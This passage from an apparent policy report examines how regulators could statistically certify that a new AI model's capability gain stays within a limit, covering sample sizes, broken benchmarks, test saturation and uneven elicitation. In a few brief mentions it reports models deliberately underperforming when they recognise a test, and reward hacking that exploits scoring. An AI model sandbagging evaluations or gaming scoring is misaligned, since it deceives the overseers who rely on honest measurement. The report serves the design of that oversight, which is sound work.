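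Statisticians have good tools for finding a difference between two models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), by Kübler and colleagues, uses a version of McNemar's test, which is based only on the items where the models disagree and measures whether one model wins more of them than chance would predict. Singh objects that detecting differences is not enough to certify that two models are nearly equal. For that, testers must choose a margin in advance and show that the difference is smaller. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin beforehand.

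A step limit also needs certification, and the limit can serve as the margin. Suppose the limit is 5 points, the test has 60 items and the models disagree on 25% of them, so the standard error is 6.5 points. If the regulator must prove a violation before blocking a candidate, the measured step has to exceed 15.6 points. A candidate whose true step was 10 points, twice the limit, would pass about 81% of the time, which would give developers an incentive to prefer small, noisy tests.

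Suppose instead that the developer must show that the step is within the limit. On the same 60 items, a candidate could pass only by scoring at least 5.6 points worse than the baseline. Even a model with no improvement would fail about 81% of the time. This is harsh because the test is small, and the developer can fix that by supporting a larger one. Under this rule, uncertainty about the size of the step counts against the candidate, as it should if the purpose is to avoid a jump that nobody was prepared for.

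### A limit of 5 points and a true step of 2

Take a candidate whose true step is 2 points under a limit of 5. Both models get about half the items right, and their results correlate at 0.5. The regulator accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true step is exactly 5 points, and wants this candidate to pass 80% of the time. The number of items follows in four steps:

1. The measured step must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit, or the candidate fails.
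2. For the candidate to pass 80% of the time, that cut-off must also be at least 0.842 standard errors above its true step of 2.
3. The 3 points between 2 and 5 must therefore cover 2.487 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most about 1.2 points.
4. The variance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5/n, or 0.25/n, which makes the standard error 50/√n points. Setting this equal to 1.2 gives about 1,700 items.

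If the models took different items, the variance would be 0.5/n, and each model would need about 3,400 items. In the shared design the cut-off is 3 points, and the remaining 2 points are a guard band, a margin the regulator keeps between the measured step and the legal limit to allow for error.

The answer depends heavily on the true step, which nobody knows in advance.

| True step | Shared items needed for an 80% chance of passing | Chance of passing with 1,700 items |
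|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 620 | 99% |
| 1 point | 970 | 95% |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 80% |
| 3 points | 3,900 | 50% |
| 4 points | 15,500 | 21% |
| 5 points | No number is enough | 5% |

A candidate at 4 points is within the limit of 5 but will usually fail a test of 1,700 items. In practice the limit therefore works more like a limit of 3, and developers would plan for that. Singh found the same steep increase in the number of items needed when using real disagreement rates. Certifying that a compressed model is within 3 points of the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, takes 962 items if there is no true difference. A margin of 2 points takes 2,164, and a margin of 1 point takes 8,656.

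The number of items needed also depends on the assumed correlation. In Singh's collection, the typical pair of models disagreed on 12% of items, and at that rate the example would need only about 820 items. But each pair consisted of a model and its own compressed copy. A new model and its predecessor would probably disagree more often, so 25% seems a safer assumption for planning. Harder questions do not necessarily require a longer test. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, needed 749 items at the 2-point margin, far fewer than MMLU, because its results changed less between versions.

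Few tests of dangerous abilities come close to 1,700 items. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. If the baseline and candidate models each tried all 228 tasks once and their results differed on a quarter of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be 3.3 points. The candidate would then have to score slightly below the baseline to satisfy a 5-point limit. For a candidate with a true step of 2 points to have an 80% chance of passing, the limit would have to be about 10 points. A regulator that wanted the 5-point limit would need many more tasks, and more still if it judged several domains together.

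Scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for measuring a step in capability, because they change very little when the model improves. This is true even though their standard error is small, since p(1 − p) is small there.

### What ten attacks can show

The UK AI Security Institute's 32-stage attack simulation, The Last Ones, is among the best public tests of cyber offence. Anterola and colleagues, who based their cyber estimates partly on it, call it the best available public proxy for the kind of autonomous ability that companies' cyber thresholds describe, but they also say that better estimates are a priority.

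AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 3 attacks in ten and a newer one completed 6. A limit of two additional completed attacks in ten would have blocked the newer checkpoint.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to support that ruling. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 37% that two equally capable checkpoints would divide nine successes at least this unevenly. A 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of roughly 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. The data do not establish that the newer checkpoint broke the limit, and they are even weaker evidence that it stayed within the limit. To distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with 80% power, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

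The improvement was still probably real. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI describes the version released in April as much stronger than the early one, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. An expert can reasonably combine such evidence and conclude that a jump occurred, but a regulator could not if its limit were defined by ten runs of one simulation.

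Counting completed stages gives more information per attempt than recording only success or failure. The earlier checkpoint averaged six more stages than Opus 4.6 over ten attempts each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If each model's stage count had a standard deviation of 6 across attempts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 stages, less than half the six-stage gain. The 32 stages are not independent items, however, because a model that gets stuck at stage 10 never reaches the later ones.

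More attempts on the same network would also not show how the model would do on a different one. A thousand runs of The Last Ones would precisely measure the success rate on that network alone. A domain score for cyber offence requires many simulated networks, and AISI had two in its May report.

### Intervals for time horizons

METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a span of about 2.7 doublings. That is more than twice the change that a limit of one doubling per step would allow.

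Estimates for other recent models are no more precise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The two models differ by about 1.3 doublings, which is less than half the width of either interval. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration early in 2026 was real. METR's staff have also urged people not to rely on the latest figures.

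METR notes that errors in a comparison between two models are "a bit smaller" than their separate intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks. It still thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

By a rough calculation, enforcing a step limit requires much more precision than this. An interval of 2.7 doublings implies a standard error of about 0.7. If the results of two such models correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 0.7. Certifying that a model with a true step of half a doubling has stayed below one doubling requires a standard error of about 0.2, which would take roughly twelve times as many tasks. Most of them would have to be long, because the strongest models already solve nearly all the short ones. METR narrowed its intervals in January by doubling the number of tasks of eight hours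 or more. Its November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Uplift trials with a few dozen people

Uplift trials test people, who vary a great deal and are more expensive to add than benchmark questions. Anthropic's uplift ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 8% higher, at 1.97, for Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues cite both ratios without confidence intervals. Another Anthropic trial, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, had 8 to 10 people per group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

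Suppose each group in the trials behind the two ratios had ten people, and the standard deviation of individual scores was half the group's average. A 95% interval for the ratio of 1.97 would then run from about 1.3 to 3.1. If each model's trial had its own unaided group, the interval for the step between the models would run from a fall of about 40% to a doubling. Detecting a true step of 8% with 80% power would take almost 1,000 people in each of the four groups.

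Testers could halve that number by running both models in one trial and comparing the two assisted groups directly, rather than each with an unaided group. Each volunteer could also do one task with the baseline's help and a similar one with the candidate's, in random order, so that differences in skill between people largely cancel. This is like giving two models the same items, except that people learn from the first task and may therefore do better on the second.

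*Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a later trial in which people wrote virology protocols with each model's help. The protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Small samples often produce reversals like the rise to 6.6, but Opus 4.6 may really have been a worse assistant than Opus 4.5. A regulator can't tell without confidence intervals, and if chance could explain the rise, it could also explain some of the fall to 4.3. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the baseline, since the average with Mythos Preview was 2.3 failures lower than with Opus 4.6 but only 1.3 lower than with Opus 4.5.

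### Errors that more items do not remove

All the errors discussed so far are random, so they shrink as the test grows. Systematic errors push the result in one direction and stay the same size however many items testers add. If a fault adds 2 points to the measured step, going from 1,700 items to 6,800 halves the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.6 and narrows the confidence interval, but the result is still 2 points too high on average.

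Marking rules can affect a score more than the model does. Singh rescored one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A similar filter change between the baseline's test and the candidate's would shift the score by far more than any plausible step limit.

Faulty answer keys distort a comparison between two models less than they distort a single score, because they affect both models, but some error remains. If 10% of items have a wrong key that marks every correct answer as wrong, a true step of 5.4 points is measured as 4.9 and falls below a limit of 5.

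Graders' standards can also drift. Many tests use a language model to mark written answers, and its developer may update it between one clearance and the next. If the new version scores answers 2 points higher, it adds 2 points to the candidate's apparent step. Human graders can also become stricter or get tired. The remedy is to keep the baseline's answers and have the same grader mark them again alongside the candidate's, in mixed order and without labels. This will matter more as tests become more open-ended. METR's November update includes a task in which models design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and such work has no answer key.

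Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Suppose 5% of the items leaked, and a model that would have solved half of them now solves them all. Its score rises by 2.5 points. If only the candidate was trained on the leaked items, its step looks too large, and the developer has good reason to report the leak. If only the baseline was, its score is too high, so a true step of 7 points is measured as 4.5, and the developer gains from not reporting the leak.

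Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. But that finding does not carry over to other tests, so testers would have to check each domain's items against the training data of both models.

Some errors come from the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had affected its published horizons, and adding more tasks would not have revealed it. METR also searches its results for reward hacks, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and has several people review the suspicious runs. If reviewers catch most of the candidate's hacks but missed the baseline's a year earlier, the step will look smaller than it is. Testers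 can guard against this by reviewing both models' runs again under the same rules, if someone has kept the baseline's full transcripts.

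## Ceilings, floors and replacement tests

A test with thousands of sound, independent items can still fail to measure a capability step if the items are too easy or too hard for the models taking it. To enforce a step limit, testers need useful information at three levels of capability. They need it at the baseline model's level to establish where the step starts, and at the limit to separate candidates that comply from those that don't. They also need it well above the limit to measure the size of a violation, since a regulator might treat a model slightly over the limit differently from one that exceeded it five times over.

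Suppose a candidate solves all 100 items on a test. Its true success rate is probably at least 97%, but the result doesn't show how much harder the items would have to be before it began to fail. If the baseline's true score is 95%, the candidate's step is probably at least 0.5 units of latent capability (at a slope of 1), but it could as easily be 5.

A test can also hide differences between models at the bottom of its scale. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and the much weaker original GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long professional assignments. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. One finance task requires models to find the relevant facts about a company purchase in some 2,000 files,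 and a model could become much better at that search and still score zero.

When the candidate model scores at a test's ceiling, or the baseline model scores at its floor, testers learn only the minimum size of the capability jump between them. That minimum can prove a violation, but it can't show that the jump was within the limit. If the developer has to prove compliance, a candidate with a perfect score can't pass on that test.

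### Precision near the ends of a test

Under the item-response formula, the information that one item gives about a model's capability depends on the slope α and the model's chance of success p:

information per item = α² × p × (1 − p)

With n independent and equally hard items, the standard error of the capability estimate is:

standard error = 1/√(n × information per item)

An item is most informative when p, the model's chance of solving it, is 50%. At 95% or 5%, p(1 − p) is 0.0475 instead of 0.25, so a test needs about 5 times as many items for the same precision. At 98% or 2%, it needs about 13 times as many.

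The table shows six models, each exactly one unit more capable than the last, on a test with a slope of 1.

| Capability above the test's difficulty | Score | Gain on the previous model | Items needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 130 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 240 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 550 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1,400 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 3,800 |

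On a 200-item test, the final improvement means solving about two more items, although it is as large as the improvement that raised the score by 23 points.

A steep slope makes a test precise over a narrow range. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep slopes are likely to saturate quickly, while shallow ones can separate models over a wider range. A test with a slope of 2 gives four times as much information as one of the same difficulty with a slope of 1 when the model is at that level of difficulty, but only about a fifth as much when the model is three units above it.

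Test designers can widen the range that a test measures precisely by mixing easy and hard items. Suppose the limit is one unit and the designers have 300 items with a slope of 1. If they match every item to the baseline's level, the standard error is 0.12 for a model at that level and 0.27 for a model three units above it. If they instead place 100 items at the baseline, 100 at the limit and 100 three units above the baseline, the standard errors for the same two models are 0.14 and 0.16. Precision at the limit hardly changes. The spread-out test is better for enforcing a step limit because it measures large steps much more precisely and loses little precision on small ones.

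### Broken items and false ceilings

Scores on a test may stop rising well below 100% because some of its items are broken. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic checks required details that the problem never specified, such as a function with a particular name, so they rejected many correct solutions.

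About 82 of the 500 problems are broken. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would be solving 97% of the sound problems. A regulator who assumed a ceiling of 100% would think the test had 19 points of room left when it had about 3.

The false ceiling also changes the size of the step. At a slope of 1, a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 units if every problem is sound. If 82 problems are impossible, the same rise is a gain of about 1.25 units on the rest, more than three times as much. The step would therefore appear to be within a limit of 0.5 units unless someone had audited the problems and found the impossible ones.

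The true figure probably lies between those two, because some models solved tasks that the false ceiling should have ruled out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the checks required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. The ceiling therefore depends on what each model has memorised, so it may differ between the baseline and the candidate.

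OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents with a human check found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

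If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed many of the broken tasks. Some tasks had checks so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Testers have to repair or remove the broken tasks and score both models again. Dividing each score by 0.7 wouldn't correct for the faults, because they raise some scores and lower others.

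An audit of failed items alone would also miss checks that are too lenient. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its SWE-bench Verified audit because o3 often failed them, so the audit could provide little evidence about the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Reviewers should also audit a random sample of the items that models pass.

### How quickly tests fill up

Even tests with few faults stop distinguishing between models once scores near the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half had saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Expert-built benchmarks resisted saturation better, but keeping test data private made no such difference, so secrecy alone won't keep a test useful.

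OpenAI's models nearly reached the maximum score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath within a few generations. Its problems can take a specialist several hours or days. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

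The September scores come from a corrected set of problems. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The June update addressed errors in 42%. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the original set marked correct answers wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Part of the rise from 38% to 97.6% may therefore come from the corrections and removals.

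Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41. Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of those, and GPT-5.6 Sol's to solving about 34. At a slope of 1, the step between the two models is 2.1 units. The step would have been 1.4 units if Astra had solved one fewer problem, and would have had no measurable upper bound if it had solved one more.

The same two models took several cyber tests without their production safeguards. The last column shows how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose.

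| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% | 21.5 points | No upper bound |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 points | 11 |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 points | 5.8 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 points | 1.7 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 6.3 points | 1.5 |

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built the newer version from flaws from the previous three months, because models might have seen older flaws in training. Astra scored at or near the maximum on the original test, while the newer one showed a large step and left Astra 61 points below the maximum. The odds in different rows are not directly comparable, because the tests have different slopes and require different skills. But a regulator with only the original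 ExploitBench could not have determined whether Astra's step was large or enormous.

Organisations that rank models now routinely replace their tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current index and fourteen retired ones. The retired tests include FrontierCode 1.1, which OpenAI was still reporting when it launched Astra. In February, METR (2026) called its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", only weeks after releasing it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

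### Linking an old test to a new one

If tests reach their ceilings this quickly, a regulator will often have to judge a candidate on a new test when the baseline was cleared on an old one. As with a change of domains, the best solution is to run the baseline again on the new test. This option is an advantage of a step limit over the fivefold threshold of Anterola and colleagues, which needs a scale that stays consistent for years.

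Retesting isn't always possible, however. When METR moved to its new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds.

Even if the baseline is available, the limit itself may need converting. A regulator that set a limit of 5 points on the old test has to work out what that equals on the new one. Testers can do this with anchor items, which appear in both tests. They hold the anchor items' difficulties at their old values and estimate the new items' difficulties relative to them. If models have trained on the anchor items in the meantime, the new items will look harder than they are.

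Testers can also use overlapping models, which take both tests. They plot each model's old result against its new one and fit a line:

new result = A × old result + B

B shifts every model's score by the same amount, so it cancels when testers subtract one score on the new test from another. A stretches or compresses the scale, so a limit of L on the old test becomes A × L on the new one.

METR's revision shows how uncertain such a line can be. METR kept 102 of the 170 old tasks unchanged, altered 53, removed 15 and added 73. The table gives the 50% time horizons, in minutes, of seven models that METR measured on both versions.

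| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When results are measured in doublings, matching the spread of the seven models on both suites gives A = 1.27, so a limit of one doubling on the old suite would become 1.27 doublings on the new one. Without the two versions of GPT-4, A falls to 1.06. The regulator should rely mainly on recent models, because it will be judging steps at their level, but that leaves it fewer models to fit, covering a narrower range.

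Changing the test suite can still change the verdict on an individual model. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.07 doublings on the old suite and 0.58 on the new one. A limit of one doubling would have blocked Opus 4.5 on the old suite and cleared it on the new one, and converting the limit would not have changed either result. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

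If the baseline has only an old result, the error in the link adds to the error of the step:

error of step² = error of candidate² + error of baseline² + error of link²

For the five recent models, horizons were on average about 0.3 doublings longer on the new suite. Individual models still typically differed from that average shift by about 0.2 doublings. Certifying that a step of half a doubling is below one doubling requires a total standard error of about 0.2 doublings. Adding a linking error of the same size raises the total to about 0.3, which is too much. The error before linking is probably also larger than 0.2, because the models no longer take identical items, which would have reduced it.

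METR changed its tasks and the software that runs them at the same time. To separate the effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, so the apparent step between them grew from 0.4 doublings to 1.1 on the same tasks. Much of this change may be noise, and on the new tasks the old and new software gave very similar results for the three models METR tested. Even so, a regulator should change the tasks and the software at different clearances, so that it can tell which moved the result.

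### When the analysis changes

Testers can also alter a step by changing how they analyse results. METR's calculation had included a penalty that made its fitted curves too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. METR corrected this in March 2026, which reduced recent values by up to 20%. If a candidate's horizon fell by 20% and its baseline's stayed the same, the step between them would shrink by about 0.3 doublings.

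METR (2026) also examined other choices in its analysis and found that they mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the top of the suite. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of where this model starts to fail. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, and there were too few long tasks to constrain the other end. A regulator would struggle to defend a ruling based on a measure that can fall when a model does better.

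A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. If Opus 4.5's horizon had not changed, the step between the two models would have fallen from 1.3 doublings to about 0.6. Almost all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks that Opus 4.6 did unusually well on. METR found no sign of cheating, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

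METR tried fitting one slope to all models, which would suit a step limit well. It normally fits a separate slope for each model, which is why the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was more than twice as large at a 50% success rate as at 80%. With a shared slope, a step is the same number of doublings at every success rate, so the regulator doesn't have to choose a rate. The shared slope also best predicted how models would do on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

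### A rule for retiring tests

A regulator could turn this into a rule that an inspector can check. The figures below assume a limit of 0.5 units of latent capability and a test slope of 1, and the percentages would be different for a test with a different slope.

1. Before each clearance, reviewers check every item that the baseline failed and a random sample of those it passed. They repair or remove broken items, and testers then rescore both models.
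2. A test counts towards clearance only while the baseline scores at least 10% and a model three limits above the baseline would score no more than 95%. The baseline must therefore score between 10% and 81%.
3. A replacement test comes into use when the baseline reaches 61% on the old one. The two tests run together for at least two clearances, and a candidate must stay within the limit on both.
4. The old test stays in use until at least five models have scored between 10% and 90% on both tests. If the baseline passes 81% before then, clearances wait.

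If a test has room above the baseline for three times the permitted gain, a candidate that scores above 95% has almost certainly broken the limit, so a ruling doesn't have to wait for the exact size of the step. Work on a replacement test starts when the baseline reaches 61%, because two steps of the full permitted size would then take it to 72% and 81%. Each cleared model can gain at most 0.5 units, so a baseline that starts at 10% needs more than seven such steps to reach 81%. That could take two years or two months, depending on how often developers seek clearance.

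The fourth condition prevents a regulator from switching to a test that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Similarly, GDPx could not yet replace an easier test of financial work, because nearly every model scores zero on it. Under these rules, a replacement can be at most about 2.6 units harder than the test it replaces. Requiring five models is a matter of judgment, and METR's results suggest that five may be too few to estimate the stretch between two scales well.

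If the same slope applied to the tests that Astra took, GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would have been too high for a baseline, and the regulator would have needed another mathematics test before considering Astra. ExploitBench would still have counted, with the baseline at 78.5%. Astra's perfect score there would have shown a clear violation but not its size. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the June–August version would have been too low for a baseline, so the regulator would have needed a replacement of intermediate difficulty.

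## Eliciting both models fully and equally

Even a test of the right difficulty gives the wrong step if testers draw out more of one model's ability than the other's. The elicitation shortfall is the gap between what a model could do with the best available help and what it does in the test. The two models can have different shortfalls, so:

measured step = true step + baseline's shortfall − candidate's shortfall

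The table shows three cases under a limit of 5 points.

| Case | Baseline: full ability, measured score | Candidate: full ability, measured score | True step | Measured step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shortfalls | 50, 44 | 53, 47 | 3 | 3 |
| Under-elicited candidate | 50, 48 | 59, 52 | 9 | 4 |
| Under-elicited baseline | 50, 42 | 53, 51 | 3 | 9 |

In the middle row, the regulator clears a model whose true step is almost twice the limit. In the bottom row, it blocks a model whose true step is within the limit.

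A step limit applies to the difference in capability between two models, so in principle elicitation can fall short by any amount, as long as it is the same amount for both. Because nobody can observe these shortfalls directly, the surest way to make them equal is to make both small.

A developer that wants clearance has a reason to elicit the baseline thoroughly and the candidate carelessly. The regulator could therefore let the developer help with the baseline and give the candidate to an independent team. The developer's incentive reverses once the candidate passes, because that model becomes the next baseline and a high score makes the next jump look smaller. If the developer then finds 5 extra points using methods that already existed at clearance, the earlier ruling was probably wrong.

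### What full elicitation includes

Testers first need a version of the model that tries to answer, because a model that refuses a question about viruses gets the same score as one that doesn't know. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to running it in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming.

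Testers can fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test, but not on the test items themselves. They can give it the tools a skilled person would use, such as a web browser or software for analysing programs, and try several scaffolds. They can also allow repeated attempts and a large amount of computing power. An unfinished checkpoint's capabilities are harder to elicit because it may not yet follow instructions reliably.

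The help testers give a model should match the threat they are studying. An attacker who breaks into a network can see that the attack worked, so testers can reasonably tell a model whether each attempt at a cyber task succeeded. Someone following a written plan for growing a virus may not find out for weeks whether it worked, so telling the model immediately would overstate its usefulness to that person.

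A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, which would increase the candidate's shortfall and bias the measured step downward.

### Same settings and best settings

Testers can treat two models equally by giving both the same scaffold, tools and budget, or by giving each the settings that suit it best. Suppose a baseline model scores 40% in a general scaffold and 48% in one tailored to it, while a candidate scores 42% and 54% respectively. The jump is 2 points with the same settings and 6 points with each model's best settings, so a 5-point limit would allow the candidate under the first method but block it under the second.

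A scaffold that helps both models equally doesn't change the step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) cites results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with a more general one. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower with the general scaffold, so Sonnet led by 22 points either way. If testers had used SWE-Agent for Sonnet and the general scaffold for GPT-5, Sonnet would have led by 56 points. With the scaffolds swapped, it would have trailed by 12.

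A scaffold often helps one model more than another, and this difference distorts the step. *Harness-Bench* (2026) measured the difference by predicting each score from the model's average and the scaffold's average. Kimi-K3 scored about 7 points below the prediction with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. If Kimi-K3 were the candidate and the baseline had no such mismatch, using Claude Code for both would hide about 7 points of the step. These figures are approximate because they depend on which other models are in the comparison. Leaving out one model reduced the advantage of another model and scaffold pairing from 4.6 points to 1.9.

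Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter overall. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, on average across benchmarks, changing the model could move scores by up to 45 points and changing the scaffold by up to 9. Even 9 points is larger than many plausible step limits. The analysis estimated one average effect for each scaffold, so it could not show whether a scaffold helped some models more than others.

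*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared pairs of scaffolds on the same model and found that eight of the twelve differences were within 5 points. Averaged over models, the gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, was under 2 points. But which scaffold did better depended on the model, and in one pairing on a harder set of tasks, the lead over mini-SWE-agent was 14 points.

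The domain probably explains part of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) calculated how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research and 0.15 on a test of using websites, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error. A regulator would need to check scaffold agreement in each domain. It would also need to freeze the exact version of every scaffold, since popular ones are updated more than twice a day.

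### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A player scores higher by using fewer actions relative to people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores that the nonprofit published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, a minimal scaffold in which every company's models carry forward only the notes they choose to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises old material in long conversations.

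The higher score circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this comparison without a warning.

OpenAI had already shown how badly the Standard harness suited Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

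| Settings | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 points |
| Retained reasoning and summaries for both | 38.3% | 99.9% | about 62 points |
| Standard harness for Sol, Provider Adapter for Astra | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 points |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because Sol's 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run on public games, while Astra's score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. Astra also scored at the test's ceiling. Even so, under-eliciting the baseline seems to have added about 30 points to the widely reported step.

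Even when both models are tested in the Standard harness, differences in reasoning effort can affect their scores. Astra's score there ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, while in the Provider Adapter it never fell below 96.7%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model was tested on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 7.9 points lower at high effort than at maximum, so testing the baseline at one level and the candidate at the other could produce a difference above a 5-point limit even if the models were equally capable.

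### Which standard a regulator should use

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a fair comparison because it gives no company's models special features. Shared settings are also harder to manipulate, because a developer cannot make the candidate look weaker by choosing a poor scaffold for it, or put more work into one model than the other without anyone noticing.

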